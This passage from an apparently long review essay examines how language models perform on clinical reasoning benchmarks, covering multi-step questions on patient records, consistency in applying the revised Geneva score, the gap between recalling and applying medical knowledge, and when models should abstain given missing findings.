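A language model graded the responses and agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. But on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly, kappas among the physicians were only 0.48 to 0.69. Linking a criterion to its source makes the medical claim easier to check, but physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets the criterion.

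### Sorting questions by the number of steps

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested whether models do worse on questions that need more steps. The questions came from MedAlign, a collection of 983 instructions that clinicians wrote about real patient records at Stanford, with clinicians' own answers for comparison. Basu sorted 301 of them by hop count, the number of separate inference steps that a question requires, and tested three models without extended reasoning:

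| Hops | Questions | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | List the patient's current allergies | 30.6% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 46 | Was the white cell count high on admission? | 28.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 42 | Do guidelines make this patient eligible for extra breast cancer screening? | 21.4% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 102 | Summarise all specialist consultations and flag unresolved advice | 17.6% | 14.7% | 23.5% |

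Each additional hop reduced Claude's odds of a correct answer by 28%, with a confidence interval from 8% to 44%. The reduction was 42% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5.4. All three trends were statistically significant, although GPT-5.4 did no worse with three hops than with two.

A language model assigned the hop counts before the tests began. On a sample of 50 questions, it matched the majority view of three physicians in 47 cases. The physicians agreed less with each other, with an average kappa of 0.49, and differed mostly over whether a question had two hops or three. The difference between one hop and four is therefore more reliable than the differences in between.

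Another model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. Its marks agreed almost perfectly with those of a strict physician, who accepted 13 of 100 sampled answers. A more lenient physician accepted 26, so much of the low accuracy depends on how complete an answer has to be.

Basu also tested extended thinking, which lets a model write out reasoning before it answers. Claude's accuracy still fell from 34.2% at one hop to 19.6% at four, and the decline was not significantly flatter than without extended thinking. But this was a weak test of long reasoning because Claude averaged only 70 tokens (words or parts of words) on one-hop questions and 136 on four-hop questions, out of 3,000 allowed. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it still averaged fewer than 200, and 122 of the 301 questions timed out.

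o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, used an average of 739 tokens at one hop and 1,431 at four, yet its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 18.6%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse at four hops than at one.

Telling Claude to quote the relevant entries and explain each step lowered its overall accuracy from 24.6% to 19.3%. However, the share of answers with invented facts fell from 9.6% to 0.3%, while the share with no relevant answer rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. Basu considers giving no relevant answer a safer failure than inventing facts, since a clinician who gets no answer can check the record.

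### The theory of transformer limits

Basu's explanation draws on mathematical work about transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that must answer immediately cannot do extra rounds of processing for a harder question.

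This could matter when one lookup depends on another. To find out which antibiotic a patient was taking when their kidneys began to fail, a reader must first find the date and then use it to find the drug. Mathematicians call this function composition. Basu cites a 2024 proof by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose functions if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log n$$

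Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, which collect information in parallel, $d$ is how many numbers represent each token, and $p$ is the number of bits in each number. Basu sets $n$, the number of possible values to look up, to the length of the record in tokens.

The theorem doesn't seem to apply to the models in the study. A layer with 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, which is typical of a small open model, gives about 2.1 million on the left-hand side of the condition. Basu's excerpts were at most about 2,000 tokens long, which gives at most about 22,000 on the right. The condition is not met, so the proof doesn't rule out composition even within one such layer.

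Modern models also have dozens of layers, so a later layer can use what an earlier one computed. A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token and can use its earlier steps as input. Basu cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, with enough written steps, transformers can solve problems they could not solve directly. Other proofs limit what a full stack of layers can do in one pass, and Peng and colleagues showed that long chains of lookups can require many written steps. But none of this work predicts that a modern model should have difficulty with four steps. Basu acknowledges this and uses the theory only to motivate the experiment.

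### Other explanations for the decline

Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, or about three pages. Claude answered only 30.6% of one-hop questions correctly, although finding an allergy list, for example, should be easy for a model that has the list. In three quarters of the failures, Claude gave no relevant answer. The excerpt may often have lacked the necessary information, in which case declining to answer was reasonable.

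Basu checked for this by searching each excerpt for words from the clinician's answer. The excerpt contained at least one of those words for 79% of one-hop questions and 93% to 95% of the others. But a single shared word is very weak evidence that the excerpt contained the answer. When Basu required 30% of the words to appear, only 39% to 52% of questions passed, depending on the hop count. These checks suggest that the cuts affected simple and complex questions about equally, but they don't suggest that the excerpts were sufficient for either.

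A rerun with 32,000 characters provides better evidence. Claude's accuracy stayed at 30.6% for one hop and fell from 17.6% to 14.7% for four. If missing text had caused the decline, accuracy should have recovered, especially at four hops. The result supports Basu's view that the cuts were not the cause, although a long record can far exceed 32,000 characters, and more text also gives the model more to search through.

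Adding the five short passages closest in meaning to the question raised accuracy to 40.5% on one-hop questions and 20.6% on four-hop questions. Finding the right text was evidently part of the difficulty, but mainly for simple questions.

The results also don't fit a model in which every hop is equally likely to fail. If Claude independently had a 30.6% chance of getting each hop right, it would answer 0.9% of four-hop questions correctly ($0.306^4$), but it answered 17.6% correctly. Instead, accuracy seems to take a large drop once per question, perhaps because the relevant text is missing, and then fall by about 17% of its remaining value with each additional hop.

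Even that smaller loss may not come from the number of steps, because four-hop questions are a different kind of task. About 78% of them ask the model to write something, usually a summary, while 97% of the one-hop questions ask for a fact. A summary can fail because it leaves out one item. In one case, the model gave only one of five cancer screening recommendations, and the lenient physician accepted the answer but the strict one rejected it.

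Basu adjusted for question type and found a slightly steeper decline, but one-hop and four-hop questions overlap so little in type that the adjustment can't separate the effect of type from the effect of hop count well. A better test uses only questions that ask the model to compare things. On these, Claude got 8 of 16 right at two hops, 8 of 30 at three and 4 of 20 at four. This is evidence that hop count affects accuracy, though it rests on 66 questions. Claude also did better on the two-hop comparisons (50%) than on one-hop factual questions (30%), so the type of question can matter more than an extra step.

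Systems can also be accurate on questions that take several steps. Most questions in MedCalc-Bench Verified would probably have at least three hops by Basu's definitions, and the best systems scored high on the benchmark, although they had complete notes and a program to do the arithmetic.

### Tests on full records

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of long records more directly. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions concern 976 real pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. The answers follow from explicit rules in textbooks and guidelines, so they are about as easy to check as answers to questions on scoring rules. Each model answered the same questions with only the relevant findings, with all records from the same day, and with the full record up to that day. The full records averaged about 31,000 tokens, at least 15 times the length of Basu's excerpts.

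The researchers also sorted the questions into three levels, according to whether the answer depended on one finding, several findings from around the same visit, or findings spread across the pregnancy. The last three columns show accuracy on each level with the full record:

| Model | Relevant findings only | Full record | One finding | Several findings, same visit | Findings spread over time |
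|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 68.7% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 64.9% | 61.8% | 68.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 59.8% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 52.3% |
| Average of all 17 models | 73.0% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 58.9% | 54.2% |

The models scored an average of 14.5 percentage points lower when they had to find the evidence. The average was also about 7 points lower on questions with the most scattered evidence than on the simplest questions, which partly supports Basu. However, three of the four models listed by name did at least as well with several findings from one visit as with a single finding. The models seem to have more trouble with evidence from different dates than with a larger number of findings.

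A better search method removed most of the difference in accuracy between question levels. Xiang and colleagues had three Qwen3.5 models work out what information a question required and then search the record repeatedly. Compared with reading the whole record at once, this raised average accuracy from 59.6% to 64.2% and reduced the gap between the simplest and most scattered questions from 4.9 points to 1.7, with only about 16% more tokens. Basu found that retrieval did not significantly flatten the decline in accuracy, but that study used a single search for five short passages, with no follow-up searches.

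Errors also tended to cluster in the same patients. Among 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the second question correctly 61.4% of the time when it got the first right and 48.8% when it got the first wrong. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no clustering. A hospital that checks a model on one question per patient could therefore underestimate how often some patients get repeated wrong answers.

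These tests were limited to fast, inexpensive versions of the commercial models rather than the strongest available, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the open models because it often overran the length limit. Even the best model got a fifth of the questions wrong when it was given exactly the findings it needed, so searching the record was not the only problem.

Real records contain only what staff wrote down, so when a model misses a diagnosis, researchers can't always tell whether it reasoned badly or the record was incomplete. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 1,268 patients from medical exam material and setting their diagnoses before a language model assembled the records. Physicians who tried to tell these records from real ones were right only 53% of the time.

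The best of ten models scored 0.73 at reconstructing patients' diagnoses, on a version of F1 that gives more weight to severe conditions. On a matched subset, the model was level with the average of seven physicians, although the best physician scored 0.89. Without the physicians' scores, readers could easily mistake 0.73 for a failure specific to language models.

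## Experiments on knowing a rule versus applying it

To score a patient without help, a model has to choose a suitable rule, know its points and thresholds, and apply them to that patient. Most benchmark questions name the rule, so they don't test the choice. They also rarely ask the model to state the rule on its own, so it's hard to tell whether a wrong total comes from misremembering the rule or misapplying it. Grading each step helps, but only when the model shows its working. A few experiments instead test these abilities separately.

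### Choosing the rule

In an early test from 2024, Wan and colleagues asked nine models to choose the right clinical calculator for shortened case reports, without looking anything up. The 1,009 questions covered 35 calculators. Each question offered four calculators and "None of the above", which was the right answer a fifth of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 75.4% of all the questions right. On the 100 questions that two medical trainees also answered, it got 66.0%, about level with the weaker trainee (69%) and clearly behind the stronger one (90%).

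Two annotators attributed 49.3% of the strongest models' errors to misunderstanding the case and only 7.1% to wrong beliefs about a calculator. The 7.1% may be too high, because the researchers' example of a wrong belief is o1's statement that a cardiovascular risk calculator is only for people without a history of the disease, which is true of the standard American version. In other cases, the model chose a calculator that the annotators considered a reasonable alternative to the one in the answer key.

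More recent systems also have trouble choosing calculators. Zhao and colleagues calculated F1 on the calculators chosen rather than the findings extracted. Their own system, running on gpt-oss-120b, had an F1 of 99.6% when the question named the calculator. F1 fell to 60.0% when the question gave only a clinical goal and the case required several calculators. Leaving out the calculator's name doesn't fully explain the drop, because F1 was 87.2% on the 62 nested cases, whose questions didn't name the calculator either.

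The answer key may explain some of this. For most cases with several calculators, the researchers took a note from MedCalc-Bench and listed every calculator the benchmark had paired with it. GPT-5.1 then wrote a question to fit the note. The pairings were based partly on whether the note contained the right data, so the listed calculators aren't necessarily the ones a doctor would want, and a system can lose marks for a sensible choice.

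On the database tasks of *MedMCP-Calc*, Claude Opus 4.5 chose 67% of the right calculators, the highest share among existing models, and many models chose around 30%. The skill seems trainable, since the researchers' own small model rose from 20% to 57% after training on 1,000 scenarios with worked-out plans and examples of tool use.

A model's choice of scoring rule is hard to grade because several rules can suit one patient. It is much easier to grade whether the model knows a rule's points and whether it adds them up correctly.

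### The revised Geneva score

Doctors use the revised Geneva score when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and need to decide which tests to order. Le Gal (2006), in *Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department*, presented it as a score that does not depend on a doctor's own impression of the patient. It has eight items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
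| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lung | 3 |
| Surgery or a fracture within the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain when the doctor presses on the deep veins of the leg, with swelling on one side | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 means a low probability of a clot, 4 to 10 an intermediate probability, and 11 or more a high probability. Among the patients Le Gal used to validate the score, 8% of the low group, 28% of the intermediate group and 74% of the high group had a clot.

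Take a 72-year-old with a heart rate of 104 who had surgery three weeks ago and now has pain in one leg. The patient has never had a clot, doesn't have cancer, isn't coughing up blood, and has no tenderness or swelling in the leg. The total is

$$1 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 11$$

which is just enough for the high category. A 48-year-old with the same findings would score 10 and fall in the intermediate category.

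The category affects which test a patient gets first. MDCalc advises going straight to a CT scan for a high-probability patient. For a low-probability patient, it suggests a D-dimer blood test and no further tests if the result is negative. A high-probability patient who is misclassified as low-probability could therefore miss out on a scan.

### An earlier test with chest pain scores

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) asked GPT-4 to estimate the risk of 10,000 simulated patients in five separate sessions. Each patient had some combination of the seven findings in the TIMI score, a rule for chest pain that gives 1 point for each finding. GPT-4's estimates, converted to the same scale, correlated closely with the TIMI score (0.898) but differed from it 45% of the time. With HEART, another chest pain score,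 the correlation was 0.928 and the estimates differed from the score 48% of the time.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how much weight it had given each finding. Its answers didn't match the TIMI score and changed from session to session. It reported weights of 1.40 to 1.75 points for known coronary artery disease and −0.35 to 0.70 for recent aspirin use. GPT-4 was evidently not using the TIMI score's points, so the test couldn't show whether it would have applied them correctly.

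### Testing every possible patient

Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, separately tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, knew the score's points and whether it could use the score. To test its knowledge, they listed the score's findings without naming the score and asked the model for a numerical weight for each. They did this ten times, then ten more times with everyday wording and a different order. The model gave the exact published points all 20 times.

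The researchers then asked the model to classify patients. The score has seven yes/no findings, counting age over 65 as one, and three heart rate bands, so there are only

$$2^7 \times 3 = 384$$

possible patients. Heston and Hwang tested all of them. For each one, they described a patient with a suspected clot and asked for a single word: low, intermediate or high. They never mentioned the score.

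The researchers described each patient in two ways, both giving the age and heart rate as numbers. The first description listed the other six findings and marked each as present or absent. For the 72-year-old, surgery and leg pain would be marked present and the other four absent. The second description listed only the findings that were present, which for this patient would be surgery and leg pain, and stated that anything not listed was absent, so both contained the same information. The researchers ran each version twice, for a total of 1,536 answers.

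The model agreed with the score on an average of 41.7% of patients when the prompt listed absent findings and 62.6% when it didn't. The table shows the number of patients in each category for the two runs:

| Category by the score | Absent findings listed? | Model: low | Model: intermediate | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11 patients) | Yes | 11 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Low (11 patients) | No | 11 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
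| Intermediate (156) | Yes | 91 / 103 | 64 / 53 | 1 / 0 |
| Intermediate (156) | No | 45 / 38 | 91 / 103 | 20 / 15 |
| High (217) | Yes | 52 / 53 | 72 / 76 | 93 / 88 |
| High (217) | No | 4 / 2 | 78 / 84 | 135 / 131 |

The score puts 217 of the 384 patients in the high category, so a program that always answered "high" would agree with it 56.5% of the time. With absent findings listed, the model agreed less often than that, though its answers still tracked the score to some extent. The program's weighted kappa would be 0, while the model's was 0.31 with absent findings listed and 0.54 without them.

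Most of the disagreements were in one direction. The model put 24.2% of the high-probability patients in the low category when the prompt listed absent findings, compared with 1.4% when it left them out. An addition mistake is unlikely to cause such an error. The high category starts at 11 points and the low category ends at 3, so a model using the score's thresholds would have to be off by at least 8 points, and no single item is worth more than 5.

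### Changes from one run to the next

The model often gave different answers to the same prompt. Between the two runs, the category it assigned changed for 102 patients (26.6%) when absent findings were listed and for 88 (22.9%) when they were not.

This randomness doesn't explain most of the disagreement with the score. With absent findings listed, the model's answers were consistent for 73.4% of patients but matched the score for only 41.7%. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would make the results more stable, but many would still differ from the score.

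### When the model showed its working

The prompt asked for one word, but the model wrote out its reasoning in 392 of the 1,536 answers. It named a Geneva score, the expected choice, in 91% of these, although the prompt had not mentioned it. In most of the rest, it named the Wells rule, another rule for pulmonary embolism.

In 294 answers, the model named a Geneva score, didn't mention the Wells rule, and stated a total. These answers are the most direct test of whether it could apply the score. The total was right in 104 of 197 answers (53%) when absent findings were listed and in 89 of 97 (92%) when they weren't.

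Some of the wrong totals may come from a different version of the score. *Simplification of the revised Geneva score* (2008) tested a version with more uniform points, because unequal points could lead to mistakes in an emergency. Seventeen of the model's 101 wrong totals matched the totals from this version, but counting them as correct raises the figures only to 61% and 93%.

The comparison between 53% and 92% has a weakness because the experiment did not control when the model wrote out its reasoning. The model did so more than twice as often when the prompt listed absent findings. The answers with and without written reasoning may therefore involve different patients, and one group may have been harder to score.

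Krohn-Grimberghe found that recall was the main difficulty on MedCalc-Bench, but recall does not easily explain the wrong totals here. The model recalled every point value correctly when asked, and the prompt described each patient in a short, clear list, yet the model still got many totals wrong. It may recall the points less reliably during a calculation than when asked to list them. If so, a hospital can learn little about how well the model will score patients from a test that asks for the list.

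### The dominance test

A model's risk categories could differ from those of the revised Geneva score because the model has its own consistent way of estimating risk. Heston and Hwang tested this by comparing pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient had every finding that the other had, a heart rate in the same or a higher band, and at least one difference that added risk. A consistent method should never put that patient in a lower risk category than the other.

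This holds for any rule that adds up points, as long as no finding has negative points. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 when a finding is present in patients A and B and 0 when it is absent, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that finding, then

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ and } w_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i a_i \ge \sum_i w_i b_i$$

Patient A's total is at least as high as patient B's, so no choice of thresholds can put A in a lower category. The test doesn't require the Geneva points to be correct.

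There were 12,738 such pairs. The model gave the patient with more risk factors the lower category in 3.0% and 2.5% of pairs when the notes listed absent findings, and in 3.3% and 2.3% when they did not. These rates are low, but most of the pairs were easy. The two patients differed by a single finding or one step in heart rate in only 1,600 pairs. In the rest, one patient was worse off by at least two such steps.

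The category the model assigned changed between runs for about a quarter of patients, so some violations probably occurred because it happened to rate one patient low and the other high, not because it has contradictory beliefs about risk. Either way, a hospital patient can get a lower category than someone who has fewer risk factors.

### Why the wording mattered

Heston and Hwang think the explicit list of absent findings most likely caused the difference in results between the two wordings. A model might treat each "absent" as evidence against a clot, although the score only gives no points for it. They acknowledge that the prompts also differed in length and density, which they didn't test separately. They call this comparison exploratory because they wrote the shorter version after seeing the model's low ratings in the first results.

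They also compared patients with the same total but different numbers of absent findings. For example, a patient with a previous clot (3) and a tender, swollen leg (4) has 7 points from two findings. An older patient (1) with recent surgery (2), cancer (2) and coughing of blood (2) also has 7 points, but from four findings, so fewer are absent. When the model put two such patients in different categories, it usually put the one with more absent findings in the lower category.

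This could be a sign of trouble with negation, but a simpler explanation is that the model partly counts risk factors instead of adding up their points. At the same total score, a patient with more absent findings has fewer present ones, each worth more points, so counting would produce the same pattern.

The results fit this explanation better. With absent findings listed, the model put the patient with more of them in the lower category about 1.6 times as often as in the higher one. Without the list, the ratio was 2.3 in one run and 3.0 in the other. If reading the word "absent" caused the pattern, the pattern should have been weaker without the list. The wording clearly changed the model's answers, but negation may not be the reason.

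### Which findings survive the objections

The low agreement with the revised Geneva score doesn't necessarily mean the model chose the wrong categories, because nobody told it to use that score. Under MDCalc's own guidance, a doctor's judgement takes precedence over any decision rule. Heston and Hwang also didn't ask the model for the score's cut-offs, so it may have been able to list the points correctly but used different cut-offs.

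The score is also only a rough guide to whether a patient has a clot. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Geneva clinical scale* applied it to 1,237 patients at a Colombian hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.506. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a clot scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The simplified version reached only 0.546. The score worked much better in Le Gal's patients, but a model's answer that differs from the score could sometimes be closer to the truth. The simulated patients have no outcomes to compare with, so the 24.2% is not a rate of missed clots.

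Several of the findings would hold even if the score were wrong or the model didn't have to use it. When a change in wording or a repeat run puts the same patient in a different category, at most one of the two categories can be right. The violations in the dominance test would be inconsistent under any sensible point values. And when the model's output identifies a Geneva score as its method, the total is either right or wrong under that score's rules, however well the score predicts clots.

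A more serious objection is that the prompt asked for a one-word answer. About three quarters of the answers contained no written reasoning, so the study probably underestimates how well Claude Opus 4.8 could classify these patients with a better prompt. But written reasoning alone wasn't enough, since almost half the stated totals were wrong when the prompt listed absent findings.

The exact percentages may not apply to real patients either. The study gives every combination of findings equal weight, including rare ones, and only 11 of the 384 patients have a low-probability score. The model agreed with the score on almost all of those 11, so overall agreement would probably be higher in an emergency department where many patients have few risk factors.

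It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models and rules, because Heston and Hwang tested only one model on one score. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to help edit the paper but did not test it. Ferreira Santos and colleagues found something similar with a different rule and other models, which often assigned risk categories that didn't match their own risk estimates. That makes a general problem more plausible, but it doesn't show how much wording would affect other models or rules.

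Despite these limits, a hospital can conclude that asking a model to recite a rule is a poor test of whether it can apply the rule. The hospital needs to test the model on notes in the format its staff use, including their lists of negative findings, and to run each case more than once. For a score this simple, it would be safer to have the model identify the findings and a calculator add the points.

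### Recognising a fact and using it

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, looked for the same gap between knowing and applying in broader clinical questions. Each question pairs a premise, such as a trial result or a patient description, with a statement. The model must decide whether the premise supports the statement (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

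The benchmark has four families of ten questions. For every question, the researchers also wrote two true-or-false statements, called probes, to check whether the model knew the relevant fact. One applies the fact correctly and the other gets it wrong. Six models answered everything ten times, both with and without a chain of thought. The table gives averages over all six models and both prompts, calculated from the published results:

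| Family | Example | Accuracy on questions | Accuracy on probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | With a cream, 8 of 20 wounds healed in 14 days; there was no comparison group. Does the cream speed up healing? | 46% | 93% |
| Compositional grounding | A patient with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Will it control blood sugar and protect the heart and kidneys? | 5% | 96% |
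| Epistemic verification | A patient has fever, flank pain, painful urination and *E. coli* in the urine, but the doctor blames a pulled muscle. Does the patient have a urinary infection? | 24% | 93% |
| Risk state abstraction | In a trial, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. Was the pain the greatest risk? | 9% | 86% |

Overall, the models got about 92% of the probes right but only 21% of the questions. (The paper's summary gives 25% for the questions, which doesn't match its tables.) A chain of thought added only 3 points. The models were also consistent. On average, 87% of the answers to a question matched the most common one.

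Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to reason with it. In the metformin example, models almost always agreed with a probe statement that the dose is unsafe with such poor kidney function, but they often failed to mention the danger when asked about the treatment's benefits.

However, the questions and probes differ in more than the need to reason. A probe states the key fact, so the model only has to recognise it. The prompt for the probes also tells the model to use established medical knowledge, while the prompt for the questions asks only how the statement relates to the premise. A model could reasonably take the question prompt as an instruction to use only the text.

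The answer key is also debatable. Random guessing among three labels would get 33% right, so scores of 5% and 9% suggest that the models consistently read the questions differently from the researchers. A dangerous dose of metformin can still lower blood sugar, so "contradiction" isn't obviously the right label. "Risk" can also mean how often something happens as well as how bad it is.

The paper is inconsistent about the correct answer to the causal questions. Its template labels an unproven claim about a drug as a contradiction, but its discussion of the wound cream treats "neutral" as correct. Neutral fits the paper's definitions better, because a trial without a comparison group neither proves nor disproves that a treatment works.

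The questions about conflicting evidence are more convincing. In the urinary infection example, some answers stated that the test results supported an infection, then rejected that diagnosis because the doctor had suggested something else. That is hard to defend as another reading of the question. Deferring to the doctor in this way would also cause scoring errors whenever a note contains a doctor's incorrect score alongside the findings that contradict it, as with the flaccid right arm scored 0. But with ten questions per family, this evidence is only suggestive.

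### Giving the model a procedure

If models know the facts but don't use them, a detailed procedure might help. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, built a system called CARENLI that divides the work into four roles:

1. A planner decides which of the four families a question belongs to.
2. A solver follows written instructions for that family. For causal claims, for example, it has to look for a comparison group.
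3. A verifier checks the solver's facts and reasoning.
4. A refiner makes any corrections.

The researchers doubled the benchmark to 80 questions and ran four models on it four times. Accuracy rose sharply compared with an ordinary chain of thought:

| Model | Method | Causal | Compositional | Epistemic | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chain of thought | 67.7% | 8.0% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
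| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CARENLI | 98.0% | 48.0% | 79.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 37.0% | 7.2% | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | CARENLI | 60.0% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% |

The solver's instructions also contain the benchmark's labelling conventions, so these gains don't show that the system reasons better in general. For instance, the instructions specify that an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction, which models using an ordinary chain of thought had to guess. Solvers with instructions for the wrong family still answered 68% to 75% of the epistemic questions correctly, much better than models using a chain of thought. This suggests that general guidance on how to label statements accounts for part of the improvement.

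The researchers consider the planner the main bottleneck. The planner identified the correct family between 36% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the family. When they supplied the correct family, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on compositional questions rose from 48% to 90%, and GPT-4o's rose from 18% to 50%. But Gemini's accuracy on causal questions fell from 98% to 90%, so a better planner wouldn't help in every case.

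There is little evidence that the verifier and refiner contributed. According to the paper's summary, the refiner corrected up to 39% of errors on epistemic questions, but 39% is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini changed, and its accuracy stayed at 64%. Refinement didn't raise accuracy for any model in any family. The verifier's published accuracy equals that of the solver's first answers in all 32 comparisons, as it would if the verifier approved every answer. Some of the figures must also be wrong, because for three models given the correct family, accuracy on risk questions halves after refinement, yet another table lists no changed answers.

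The useful part of CARENLI therefore seems to be the solver's written instructions. Scoring rules often come with instructions too, such as the NIH Stroke Scale's guidance on ataxia in a paralysed patient. A model that can repeat these instructions when asked may still not apply them, so a hospital would do better to include them in the prompt.

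## Experiments with missing information

A patient note can leave out a finding that a scoring rule needs without affecting the decision. Several experiments from 2026 test whether models can tell when a missing finding does affect the decision.

A model can go wrong either by giving a definite answer when the missing finding could still change it, which is a premature judgement, or by abstaining when the answer is already certain.

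### When a missing item matters

Suppose a decision depends on whether a patient's total reaches a threshold $T$. The lowest possible total, $S_{\min}$, gives every missing item its fewest points, and the highest, $S_{\max}$, gives every missing item its most. The case is determinable if both totals fall on the same side of the threshold:

$$S_{\min} \ge T \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < T$$

Otherwise the missing items could change the decision, and the model should abstain.

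A Glasgow Coma Scale total of 8 or less is in the range for a severe head injury. Speech can't be tested in a patient with a breathing tube, but the eye and motor responses are sometimes enough to show whether the total is in that range. If the patient doesn't open their eyes (1 point) and responds to pain only by extending the arms (2 points), the total must be between 4 and 8, because speech would add 1 to 5 points. If the patient localised pain instead (5 points), the total could be anywhere from 7 to 11, which is too wide a range to tell. Without the speech score, only 9 of the 24 combinations of eye and motor responses determine whether the total is 8 or less.

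Clinicians would still report this patient's scores item by item, without a total. The two bounds show only whether the patient's category depends on the missing item.

### ClinDet-Bench

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) used this definition to test eight models on 16 scoring rules. One rule, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and 2 points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

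A physician wrote 94 short cases, usually six per rule. The researchers started with complete cases and removed information step by step. The CHADS2 examples all describe a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation:

- **Complete.** He has high blood pressure and a previous stroke, but no diabetes or heart failure. His total is 3, so he is at high risk.
- **Incomplete but determinable.** The note mentions only the stroke. That alone is worth 2 points, so he is at high risk whatever else he has. (The paper gives his possible range as 3 to 5. It should be 2 to 5, but the answer is the same.)
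- **Undeterminable.** The note doesn't mention his medical history at all. His total could be anything from 0 to 5.

Before the test, each model explained every rule, and the physician checked the explanations. On average, the models explained 88% of the rules correctly, ranging from 11 of 16 for Llama 4 Maverick to all 16 for o3-pro. The researchers then tested each model only on the rules it had explained correctly, so that not knowing a rule would not count as bad reasoning.

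For each case, the model had to answer that the patient met the criterion, did not meet it, or that it was unable to determine this. The basic prompt asked only for the answer, and a second prompt also told the model to think step by step. A third, cautious prompt also pleaded with the model to avoid mistakes because the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for them, and told it to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure.

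With complete information, every model was right at least 93% of the time under every prompt. The table shows accuracy on the incomplete cases:

| Model | Determinable: basic | Step by step | Cautious | Undeterminable: basic | Step by step | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 81% | 85% | 11% | 57% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 97% | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
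| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 93% | 57% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 81% | 62% | 64% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 96% | 89% | 32% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 84% | 72% | 62% | 73% | 69% |

The models judged prematurely much more often than they abstained needlessly. Under the basic prompt, they gave a definite answer to 126 of the 226 undeterminable cases they received.

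The test is too small to rank the models. Each model received between 22 and 32 undeterminable cases, so GPT-4o's 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score under the basic prompt, but it was tested on only 11 of the rules. However, the gap between complete and undeterminable cases is far too large to be due to chance.

Watanabe and colleagues also did not compare the models with humans. They argue that clinicians find the task straightforward and could in theory get every case right. That may be true, but clinicians also make mistakes with scoring rules, and having a few doctors work through the 94 cases would have tested the claim.

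### What each kind of error can cost

In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a 46-year-old man's acute pancreatitis was severe according to the Glasgow-Imrie score. This rule gives 1 point for each of eight findings, and 3 or more points mean severe disease. The man's age and three of his test results earned no points. The note didn't give the other four results: calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH. So his total could be anything from 0 to 4.

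Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing results and worked out that at least three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then answered that the criterion was not met. The model may have been right about what was likely, but abstaining would have led only to a few routine blood tests, while its guess could leave a man with severe pancreatitis without closer monitoring.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. The four items in the note added up to 7, which is already in the normal range. The missing item, muscle tone, could only have added points, but the model answered that it couldn't determine the result.

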